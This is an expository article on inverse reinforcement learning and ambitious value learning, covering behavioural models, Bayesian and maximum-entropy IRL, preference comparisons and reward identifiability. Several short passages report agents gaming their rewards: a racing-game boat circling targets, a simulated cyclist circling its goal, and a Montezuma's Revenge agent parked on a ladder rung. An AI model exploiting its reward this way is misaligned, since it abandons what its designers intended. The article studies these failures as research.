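# Inferring human values from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning, ambitious value learning and the problem of a shifting target

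## What the inference is meant to deliver

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be an animal, a driver, or anyone else whose choices a computer can record. Economists do something similar when they infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases. Since about 2011, AI safety researchers have proposed using the same kind of inference to produce an account of human values complete enough to give to a machine more capable than people. This proposal is called ambitious value learning. Whether it can work depends on what the inference converges to as data accumulate, and on whether that result stays the same as the machine and the people it observes both change.

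### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to earn reward. Suppose Alice chooses every evening between vegetables and ice cream. A state describes her situation at one moment, such as what is in the fridge and how healthy she is. An action is something she can do in that state. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. For example, eating vegetables tonight makes good health tomorrow a little more likely. A reward function, R, assigns each step (a state, an action and the state that follows) a number for how much she wants it. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in every state.

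Some rewards come later than others, so the formalism needs a rate of exchange between now and later. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by a further factor of γ for every step of delay. The return of a whole course of events is then

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and the expected return J(π) is the average of G over everything that might happen when Alice follows policy π. Ranking all policies by J gives the policy ordering. Suppose vegetables cost Alice 1 in displeasure tonight and bring health worth 3 tomorrow, while ice cream brings 1 tonight and nothing after. With γ = 0.9, vegetables return −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 and beat ice cream. With γ = 0.5 they return 0.5 and lose.

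Reinforcement learning starts from R and looks for a policy with a high J, while IRL tries to infer R from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed this as the problem of extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) puts it more loosely. An agent derives a policy from an unknown R, and the learner sees the policy and has to produce a reward function R̂ that is as similar as possible to R "in some relevant sense". Which sense is relevant depends on what someone plans to do with R̂. The learner also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how wants turn into actions, because a list of Alice's dinners does not show how well she chooses.

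### Why infer a goal instead of writing it down

Goals are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims at once and it is difficult to state exactly how much weight each one gets. Anca Dragan gave more examples in her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. She works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and spent a day a week for six years at the self-driving company Waymo. An engineer there has to define passenger comfort, and decide when a car may cross a double line, which is illegal in California but sometimes the right thing to do. Dragan also described a robot told to clean a room in which somebody has built a house of cards.

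A reward that designers write down can lead to behaviour they did not foresee. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap. In an older experiment, a simulated cyclist earned reward for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle it indefinitely.

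A reward function can also be more useful than a copy of someone's behaviour, because it can be applied in new situations. A policy copied from a driver is of little use in a city where that driver never drove, but a planner given the reward function can work out how to drive there. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes with approval.

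Both reasons also apply to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews the alignment of such models as a kind of IRL, since developers build reward models from human data. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, point out that fine-tuning a model on expert answers teaches it to reproduce them but leaves no explicit objective that anyone could inspect or optimise. They inferred an objective from the answers, using eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and trained a small model on it. An AI judge then compared the trained models with the original. With 4,000 expert answers, fine-tuning followed by training on the inferred reward won 85.8% of the comparisons that had a winner, against 79.0% for fine-tuning alone and 72.1% for the inferred reward alone. With 500 answers,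 the inferred reward alone did better than fine-tuning alone, by 64.6% to 57.9%. The expert answers were written by GPT-5.1, also a language model, so these results are evidence about the technique but provide hardly any about human values.

Developers still train language models on a reward function learned from human feedback, even though the models know a great deal about what people want. In 2015 Dragan worried that a robot would not realise that people care about a house of cards, but she accepts that a current chatbot does. She now worries that developers train the system to pursue the learned reward function rather than what it already knows people want. She considers asking the model directly a promising route, though at the time of her talk rewording a moral question could flip a model's answer.

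### Ambitious value learning

According to the LessWrong entry *Value Learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed value learning in 2011 as a method in which an artificial agent would consider many possible sets of values and weigh each by its likelihood. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defined the ambitious version more sharply in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). He begins with what he calls the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour that people would want from an AI system. Computing that behaviour is a separate problem, so even a hopelessly impractical scheme counts as a solution if it would define the right behaviour in principle.

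Ambitious value learning is one candidate solution. The learner uses human behaviour to infer an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about. This is a reward function that may depend on the whole history of events. An AI system then maximises the utility function more capably than people could, and so makes the world better for them than they could themselves.

The definition assumes unlimited computation and unlimited data. Shah means unlimited data literally, so an experimenter could put a person into any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and record what they do. These assumptions let him set aside several practical problems: the system might act on the utility function before it has converged, the utility function might stop being valid in circumstances unlike those of the data, and the search might get stuck on a poor answer. He therefore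 offers the idea as a solution only to the specification problem, not to AI safety as a whole. He set out the proposal to argue that it is difficult and probably the wrong goal.

Readers of the post raised two objections that still seem good. One argued that learning from data does not avoid the problem with written goals, because somebody still has to specify which thing in the world is "the human" and how to interpret a human who is inconsistent. Another questioned the data assumption, arguing that a person with different life experiences would have different values, so behaviour in the simulated environments would not all reflect the same values. Shah suggested starting with the person as they are now, including their real memories, and adding false memories only from that moment on. He also conceded that if new experiences do make a new person with new values, this is a problem for every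 scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility, not just this one.

### Imitation and narrow value learning

Imitating people, the obvious alternative to inferring their values, can at best match their performance. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano explains that better data do not remove this limit, because a perfectly accurate model of a human leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than a person, a system has to know which of the person's choices were mistakes, and a record of those choices does not show this.

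Narrow value learning lies between copying and ambitious value learning. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital, illustrates the narrow kind with a system that learns that he wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner would know his long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after his death. It would need answers on matters like population ethics, where people are unsure and often inconsistent. Christiano doubts that there is always a single fact about what he wants.

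Shah makes the distinction slightly differently in *What is narrow value learning?*, where the narrow approach aims at good behaviour within some domain, with no promise about novel circumstances. Imitation is its simplest form, but some narrow methods can outperform the supervisor, since she can often judge a result that she could not have produced. Shah classes most work on IRL as narrow. The two approaches differ in degree, since a narrow approach whose domain covered every possible situation would be very similar to the ambitious one.

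### Four standards of success

So people who say that IRL "works" can mean quite different things. At least four standards are in play:

- Predicting behaviour: the learner gives the right probability for each thing the person might do.
- Matching performance: a policy derived from R̂ earns about as much as the person's own policy does, measured by the person's true R.
- Recovering the policy ordering: for any two policies, R̂ ranks them the same way round as R.
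- Obtaining a function that is safe to maximise: a system far more capable than the person can push R̂ as high as it will go, in situations nobody has met before, and the outcome is still good by R.

Abbeel and Ng worked to the second standard. Their method can come close to the expert's performance without finding the expert's reward function. Skalse and Abate accept this for imitation, which does not depend on inferring the expert's real preferences. But their purpose is to learn what somebody wants, and for that it matters a great deal whether the inferred preferences are the real ones.

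The last two standards are easy to confuse. If R̂ and R rank all policies the same way in some environment, the best policy for R̂ is also the best for R, so maximising R̂ there is fine. But two reward functions can agree in one environment and disagree in another, and a very capable system is likely to end up in, or create, environments that the data never covered. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a related "value generalization problem": people's behaviour can never reveal their attitude to many of the outcomes they care about. In another respect, safety requires less than the full ordering, because only the top of the ranking has to be right. Shah allows that a slightly wrong utility function might lead to very little loss.

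### A perfect predictor that is dangerous to maximise

Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables for dinner. She may enjoy them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant can predict her dinners equally well either way, but if she enjoys vegetables it should cook them more often, and if she dislikes them it should look for healthier versions of food she likes, such as ice cream.

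They build a world with three states to find out how bad the confusion can get. The common state has reward 0. The second state is a means to an end and has reward −1. The third is the end and has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state. The agent can stay or move, but a move out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. They use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 for illustration. The best policy always moves. Its average reward per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), according to a formula in the extended version of the paper (2025), or about 1.12 with these values. The worst policy goes to the second state and stays there, for an average of −1.

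Suppose a person now compares single steps, judging each by the value of the state it leads to, meaning all the reward expected from there on, as Alice does when she eats for her health. With these numbers, about 89% of the time the person prefers moving from the second state to the third over staying in the second. A common method of reward learning assumes that choices reflect only the rewards within the steps being compared. Given unlimited data, this method returns the person's value function (plus a constant) as the reward.

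The result predicts every one-step comparison correctly, including the 89% probability of that choice. But on a scale where the common state gets 0, it assigns about 16.8 to the second state and 18.9 to the third. A system that maximises these numbers will stay in the second state, where it collects 16.8 per step, because the full circuit through the common state would average only 2.1. Under the person's true reward function, staying there earns −1 per step, the worst result possible in this world. A system that copied the predicted choices would move on nine times in ten and earn about 1.10 per step.

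The learned reward matches value exactly when comparisons are one step long, while longer comparisons produce a blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight blend gives the same bad outcome when M is large enough and ε small enough, but the proof covers only their three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. Their practical example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. This clearly resembles their three-state example, though they concede that their formal definition is probably too strict to fit real settings.

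The language-model experiment shows a milder gap between prediction and use. Given an expert's answer and a model's own, the reward function that Wiliński and colleagues inferred would score the expert's higher 83% of the time for adult audiences and 91% for children. When they used it to pick the best of 16 answers by one model, the pick beat a random alternative in only 58% of decided comparisons. They suspect that the 16 answers were too alike for selection to help much.

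### How the target can move

All four standards assume that there is one fixed thing to infer, but that assumption can fail if either the learner or the person changes. The learner may revise its model of human behaviour, or the concepts it uses to describe the world, so that the same data point to a different reward function. The person may learn or change, as in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), where the demonstrator is still learning while the observer draws conclusions. The learner's own actions may also change the person, so that it then infers values it helped to produce.

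## Choosing a behavioural model and running the inference

The learner's behavioural model must give the probability of each thing Alice might do, for any reward function she might have. The learner then works backwards from what she did to the reward functions that would explain it. Later work still builds on four methods developed between 2000 and 2008. They make different assumptions about how well people choose, and each returns a single reward function, a probability for every reward function, or just a policy.

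### When every choice is the best available

The simplest model has no mistakes in it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes the observed policy to be optimal and starts by describing every reward function for which that would be true. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the condition. Let r be the list of rewards, one per state, and let P* be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy. The value v of a state is the expected return from there on, so v = r + γP*v, which gives v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if the observed action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action a would:

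(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, passes this test, because it makes all policies equally good. To choose among the reward functions that pass, Ng and Russell maximise the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best actions, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. The penalty favours reward functions that are zero in most states, and if λ is too large, the solution is zero everywhere. A cap on the size of each reward stops the margin from growing without limit. The result is a linear programme, which computers can solve reliably, but the preference for wide margins and few nonzero rewards comes from the analyst, not from the person's behaviour.

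Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent in a 16-by-16 grid. The agent acted optimally, and the learner was given its action in every square. The recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones, on a scale where 1 means proportional and random rewards score about 0. The best policy for the recovered rewards agreed with the agent's in 94% of squares. The other 6% are probably ties between equally good actions, since the constraints make the agent's own policy optimal for the recovered rewards.

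People are less consistent than this agent. Suppose Alice spends eight of her ten free afternoons in a café and two in the park. If every choice is optimal, each café afternoon implies that the café is at least as good as the park, and each park afternoon implies the reverse. Both hold only if the two are equally good, so the learner has to conclude that she is indifferent. Zhu and colleagues describe the same failure on a larger scale, where an agent switches between conflicting subgoals and the programme is likely to return zero everywhere. They propose cutting the record at the switches and fitting a separate reward function to each stretch, but this requires knowing where the switches are, which they supplied by hand in their own test.

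### The Boltzmann model

A softer assumption is that Alice usually picks the better option, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. The Boltzmann model expresses this as

P(option) = exp(β · r(option)) / Σ exp(β · r(each option)),

where the sum runs over everything she could have chosen and β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the optimality constraints return, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out. They also give a reason for the exponential form. Suppose a learner knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. The Boltzmann formula is then the prediction that assumes least beyond that fact, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

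With two options, only the difference in reward between café and park matters. Call it Δ. The formula becomes P(café) = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), and setting this to 0.8 gives

βΔ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The café is better either way, by 1.39 if β = 1 and by 0.69 if β = 2. Observing more afternoons would determine the product βΔ more precisely, but would never determine β and Δ separately.

The scale matters once something else enters the comparison. Suppose the café introduces an entrance fee, and the learner knows from another source that paying it costs Alice 1 unit of reward. With β = 1, she should still go to the café, which is now better by 0.39. With β = 2, she should go to the park, which is better by 0.31. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting β too high is particularly harmful. In the café example, a larger β makes the learner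 treat the two park afternoons as more deliberate, so it infers a smaller difference in reward. In one of the paper's illustrations, a robot with a default β inferred the reward poorly from a person's unreliable demonstrations. With a learned β, it could ask the person to compare options instead.

The model also needs the right list of options. In a demonstration that list is implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing it wrong can make the inference worse. If the park was closed on all eight café afternoons, those afternoons are no evidence of which place Alice prefers, and the other two suggest she prefers the park.

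Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which people choose optimally but respond to things the observer cannot see. The formula fits Alice's ten choices equally well whether her two park visits were mistakes or she chose the park because those days were sunny. An assistant that sent her to the café every afternoon would help her if the visits were mistakes, but would make her worse off if she was responding to the weather.

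### A probability for every reward function

Ten afternoons are not much evidence, and a single estimate of 1.39 doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses Bayes' rule to give every candidate reward function a probability. Each candidate starts with a prior, its probability before any observation. The prior is multiplied by the probability of the observed behaviour under that candidate, and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1 gives the posterior.

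Take three candidates for Alice, equally likely at the start, with β = 1:

| Candidate | Probability of her ten choices | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Café better by 1.39 | 0.0067 | 87% |
| Indifferent | 0.00098 | 13% |
| Park better by 1.39 | 0.0000016 | 0.02% |

After a hundred afternoons with choices in the same proportion, the posterior probability of indifference would be about four in a billion. But a fourth candidate, with β = 2 and a difference of 0.69, predicts exactly the same choices as the first, so observing more afternoons would never change the odds between them.

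In longer tasks an action matters mostly for what it leads to, so Ramachandran and Amir replace the immediate reward in the formula with Q*(s, a), the expected return if the person takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. They assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward rather than, for example, experimenting. They also assume that the person's policy stays fixed, which rules out someone who is still learning.

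The prior can express what the analyst already believes, such as that most states have almost no reward, or that a few are goals. If a Laplace prior is used to express the first belief, and the optimal policy is fully known, the most probable reward function is the one that Ng and Russell's programme returns. But several different reward functions may be about equally probable. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which the same policy makes sense if any one of three states has a high reward. They prefer to report the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error. The optimal policy for this mean reward function also has the smallest expected loss.

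There are far too many candidates to list, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples them:

1. Start at a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function, which differs slightly from the current one.
3. Move there with a probability that depends on how the two posteriors compare, and always move if the neighbour's is higher.
4. Repeat many times, and average the reward functions visited.

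With a uniform prior over sufficiently small rewards, the number of steps the walk needs to converge grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Once it converges, its samples represent the posterior for the data at hand, but that posterior may still be spread over many reward functions, or may concentrate on a wrong one if the behavioural model is wrong.

The method did tolerate some error in the model. Ramachandran and Amir simulated two imperfect agents, neither built to follow the Boltzmann formula, on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were still substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and led to better policies.

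### Matching the expert without finding the reward

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* guarantees a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the true reward function, without identifying that function. Abbeel and Ng describe each state by k features, each between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might record whether the car is in the right-hand lane and another whether it has just hit something. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where the learner knows the features but not the weights w, whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

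The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π are a list of k numbers, each the average discounted sum of one feature over a whole course of events. The policy's expected return is w · μ(π). So if the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, their expected returns differ by at most ε, whatever the true weights are.

The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
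2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the learner can mix the policies by choosing one at random before each run, so that the average features come close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds, times a logarithmic factor. Their bound on the number of demonstrations is very conservative. For a test with 64 features and γ = 0.99, it requires about ten million demonstrations to come within 1% of the largest possible return with 95% confidence, but in the experiment a few were enough to approach the expert's performance.

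The algorithm converges by the second of the four standards, matching performance: the learner's average feature totals approach the expert's. The weights need not converge, because the algorithm stops when no set of weights separates the expert from the learner by more than ε. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* accordingly describes the "reward function" in this method as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner's earlier attempts.

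A driving simulation shows the difference. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm produced a recognisable imitation of all five. In the "nice" style, the driver preferred the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. The learned weight was 0.0318 for the right lane, but the weights for the middle (0.0078) and left (0.0077) were almost equal. The imitation still spent about as much time in each lane as the driver had.

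The guarantee holds only for the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Suppose the right lane of one road always has the least traffic. A driver who likes the right lane and a driver who likes empty space then behave identically, and a learner can match either with the wrong weights. On another road, where trucks fill the right lane, those weights would make the learner drive differently from the expert. The guarantee is also only that the learner will do as well as the expert, which is much less than ambitious value learning needs.

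### Probabilities for whole paths

Many policies can have the same average features, and Abbeel and Ng give no principled reason to prefer one over another. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the most spread-out distribution over paths that still matches the expert's averages. It shows no preference among paths beyond what the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has the Boltzmann form again, with whole paths as the options:

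P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path)),

where f(path) is the path's total of each feature and θ holds the reward weights. To fit the weights, the learner starts with a guess, computes how much of each feature the model expects, and compares this with the demonstrations. If drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. The adjustments stop when the totals match. With certain outcomes the problem has no false peaks, so the search cannot get stuck on a poor answer. Once the totals match, the learner has the same performance guarantee as Abbeel and Ng.

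The inferred values can depend on whether the model treats the options as whole paths or single actions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two places. Routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch, and route 3 branches off at the start. A model of whole paths gives each route a probability of one third. A model of single actions, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, gives route 3 a half and the others a quarter each, because the driver first chooses between two directions. If a driver actually uses each route a third of the time, the path model implies that the routes are equally good, but the action model, with β = 1, implies that routes 1 and 2 are better than route 3 by ln 2, or about 0.69. In the café example a different β changed only the scale, but here the choice of model also changes the ranking of the routes.

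Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. The predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. These differences are statistically significant but modest, and they measure only how well each model predicts routes. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward function, so the test cannot show whether the method recovered it.

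The 2008 method relies on an approximation when actions have uncertain outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, as the most popular formulation at the time. It works action by action, but the value of an action includes a bonus for the number of good options it leaves open. In the three-route example, this bonus is ln 2, which makes the routes equally likely again.

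All of these methods need a lot of computation because the learner has to work out how a person would behave under one candidate reward function after another. With d continuous state variables and a grid of N points for each, each calculation covers Nᵈ states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids this repetition by first estimating how likely the person is to take each action, which is an ordinary classification problem, and then solving one linear equation for the rewards. The analyst has to make an assumption about the rewards in advance, such as that doing nothing has a reward of zero, because even a perfect fit to behaviour leaves many reward functions possible.

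### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

Since people can often judge an answer that they could not have written, developers of language models collect comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks one, and the developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, so that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, the reward model should score it 1.39 higher than B, just as Alice's café scored 1.39 higher than the park. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to demonstrations and comparisons. They treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, and a comparison as a choice between the two options on the screen. A comparison therefore usually rules out fewer reward functions,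 but there is no uncertainty about what the options were.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this model to short video clips of an agent's behaviour. A person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, in which case the pair was excluded. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards within it, and the paper compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of about 241 points corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. Summing the rewards within a clip is itself a behavioural model, the one that failed in the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes the same formula for self-driving cars, with annotators picking the more ethically appropriate of two simulated drives.

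For language models, the developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model's probabilities to fit the raters' preferences, so the reward function is implicit in the policy and no separate reward model is needed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* counts this as IRL too. According to this review, a separate reward model can give better results with careful tuning, while the direct method is more stable and less prone to over-optimisation.

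According to the review, picking the best of several answers requires only ranking them correctly, not scoring them on the right scale. A simple classifier that labels preferred answers as good and rejected ones as bad can also rank answers correctly, and it often does better than Bradley–Terry when the ratings are noisy.

### Current uses and results

The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%, which shows that an inferred reward function can be very useful on roads like those in the data.

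Economists also want to use their estimates to predict what people will do under untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. A 2022 study inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. It predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on getting the owners' preferences right, not just their behaviour under the existing tax.

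In the language-model experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, all the expert answers came from one model, but human raters vary in skill, as do the operators who give demonstrations to robots. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that this variation is a problem for methods based on likelihood, which tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often, even when they shouldn't do it. They prove that a maximum entropy method, even with a separate β for each person, can keep a constant error on data from which their own method gets arbitrarily close to a correct answer. The same is true of a method that ranks the demonstrators.

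Their alternative loosens Ng and Russell's constraints. The analyst sets a limit on how far each person's behaviour may fall short of optimal, and the learner keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding people can only shrink this set. If their behaviour is varied enough, the set can shrink to the right answer even when nobody in the data is close to optimal. In experiments in a grid world and on language-model fine-tuning, this method did better than the alternatives.

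The declared limits serve the same role as β in the Boltzmann model, and the analyst has to supply them. Suppose the rewards of the café and the park add up to 1, and the analyst declares that Alice falls short of the better option by at most 0.1 on average. If the café is better by Δ, she loses 0.2Δ on average by visiting the park two times in ten, so Δ can be at most 0.5. If the park is better, she loses 0.8 times the difference by visiting the café the other eight times, so the difference can be at most 0.125. Her behaviour is then compatible with either preference, and with indifference. A tighter limit would narrow the range, but it could exclude her true reward function if she is less careful than the analyst declares.

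## Checking what behaviour can and cannot identify

A learner may know exactly how Alice turns her wants into choices, including her β and her discount rate. It may also know the transition probabilities and have watched her long enough to know her policy perfectly. Even then, several reward functions may fit that policy equally well. This is partial identifiability, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple case in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A. A learner that does not know how rational Alice is faces a further ambiguity.

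### Three changes that preserve the policy ordering

Skalse and Abate work out how far two reward functions can differ and still rank all policies the same way. They need three kinds of change:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number c, so R₂ = c · R₁.
- Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. It adds the discounted potential of the state where a step ends and subtracts the potential of the state where it starts: R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
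- Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible results of an action but keeps the average the same: E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a, where the average runs over the next state S′.

They prove that two reward functions give the same ordering of policies in an environment exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

Scaling only changes the units of reward. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 0 for both has the same average as 100 for one and −100 for the other. In shaping, the potential added at the end of one step is subtracted at the start of the next, so over a whole course of events only −Φ(first state) remains, whatever the person does.

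Take a world with two states, A and B, where a person can stay or move at every step. The discount rate is 0.9 and the true reward is zero everywhere. Now shape it with potentials of 0 for A and 10 for B:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

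A person with the rewards in the right-hand column is indifferent between all policies, although the rewards look like those of someone who is desperate to reach B and hates to leave it. Going from A to B and staying there earns 9 once and then −1 at every later step. Those later steps are worth −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9 in total, so the plan is worth 9 − 9 = 0, the same as staying in A. Someone who starts in B gets −10 by staying and −10 by leaving. A single entry in an inferred reward function may therefore reveal nothing about what the person wants.

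The subtraction matters as much as the addition. The reward learned in Marklund and colleagues' three-state world lacked the subtraction, so staying in a promising state kept earning reward.

### What the policy pins down

If Alice is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, her policy determines her reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Neither shaping nor redistribution changes the policy ordering, so the inference meets the third of the four standards, at least in the environment where the learner observed her. The inferred ordering converges, although the individual rewards need not.

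Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much stays open. They use the causal entropy model and let rewards depend on the state and the action. Pick any list of state values v at all. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy π and gives the states those values:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where λ measures how noisy the choices are, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′, and the sum runs over all next states. In a grid with 100 squares and four actions there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. One number per square is missing. Alice's choices reflect what an action brings now plus what it leads to later, and data from one environment do not separate the two.

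*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that the rewards for actions the observed policy never takes are also undetermined.

The simplest choice is to set v to zero everywhere. The reward for an action is then λ times the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Alice's ten afternoons, ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 gives the same 1.39 as before. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that this reward function is enough to compare any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount rate stay the same. But a reward function built this way can fit any policy that gives every action some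 probability, even the policy of somebody who does not follow the model. So a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that the behavioural model is right.

The learner can infer less from optimal behaviour. If Alice always chooses the best option and goes to the café every day, the learner finds out that the café is at least as good as the park and the gym, but not which of those two she prefers. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour is guaranteed to reveal the whole ordering only in a world with one state and two actions. If two options tie for best and Alice only ever picks one of them, the learner cannot even tell which policies are optimal.

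We would learn more from Alice if her choices were noisier. If she visits the café 80% of the time, the park 15% and the gym 5%, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 implies that the park's reward exceeds the gym's by ln 3, or about 1.10. We can infer this from her mistakes only if they follow the formula.

Mistakes can also be very rare. With β = 1, Alice would pick an option that is worse by 10 about once in 22,000 choices. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a learner facing another player with an unknown reward function. Its error bound for recovering the exact reward also depends on the probability of the rarest action, which can be exponentially small. Assuming unlimited data hides how many observations the learner would need.

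### Using the reward function somewhere else

This ambiguity does no harm while the environment and the discount rate stay the same. It starts to matter when someone uses the inferred reward function in a different environment, which was one of the main reasons for inferring it.

Shaping cancels only at the discount rate that appears in its formula. Suppose the person has no preference for or against B, and a system uses the shaped rewards from the table. With a discount rate of 0.5, going to B and staying is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the system heads for B. At 0.99 the same plan is worth 9 − 99 = −90, so the system avoids B.

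Redistributing reward causes problems when the dynamics change. Any method that returns a single reward function must choose one from the set that fits the behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule, which at least makes explicit what the estimate converges to. The convention that doing nothing earns zero reward can fail even in the two-state world.

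Suppose the person actually likes B, so each step starting in B earns 1 and each step starting in A earns 0. If an analyst requires that staying put earns 0, the only reward function that fits the behaviour gives 9 for going from A to B and −9 for going back. This function ranks every policy correctly at a discount rate of 0.9.

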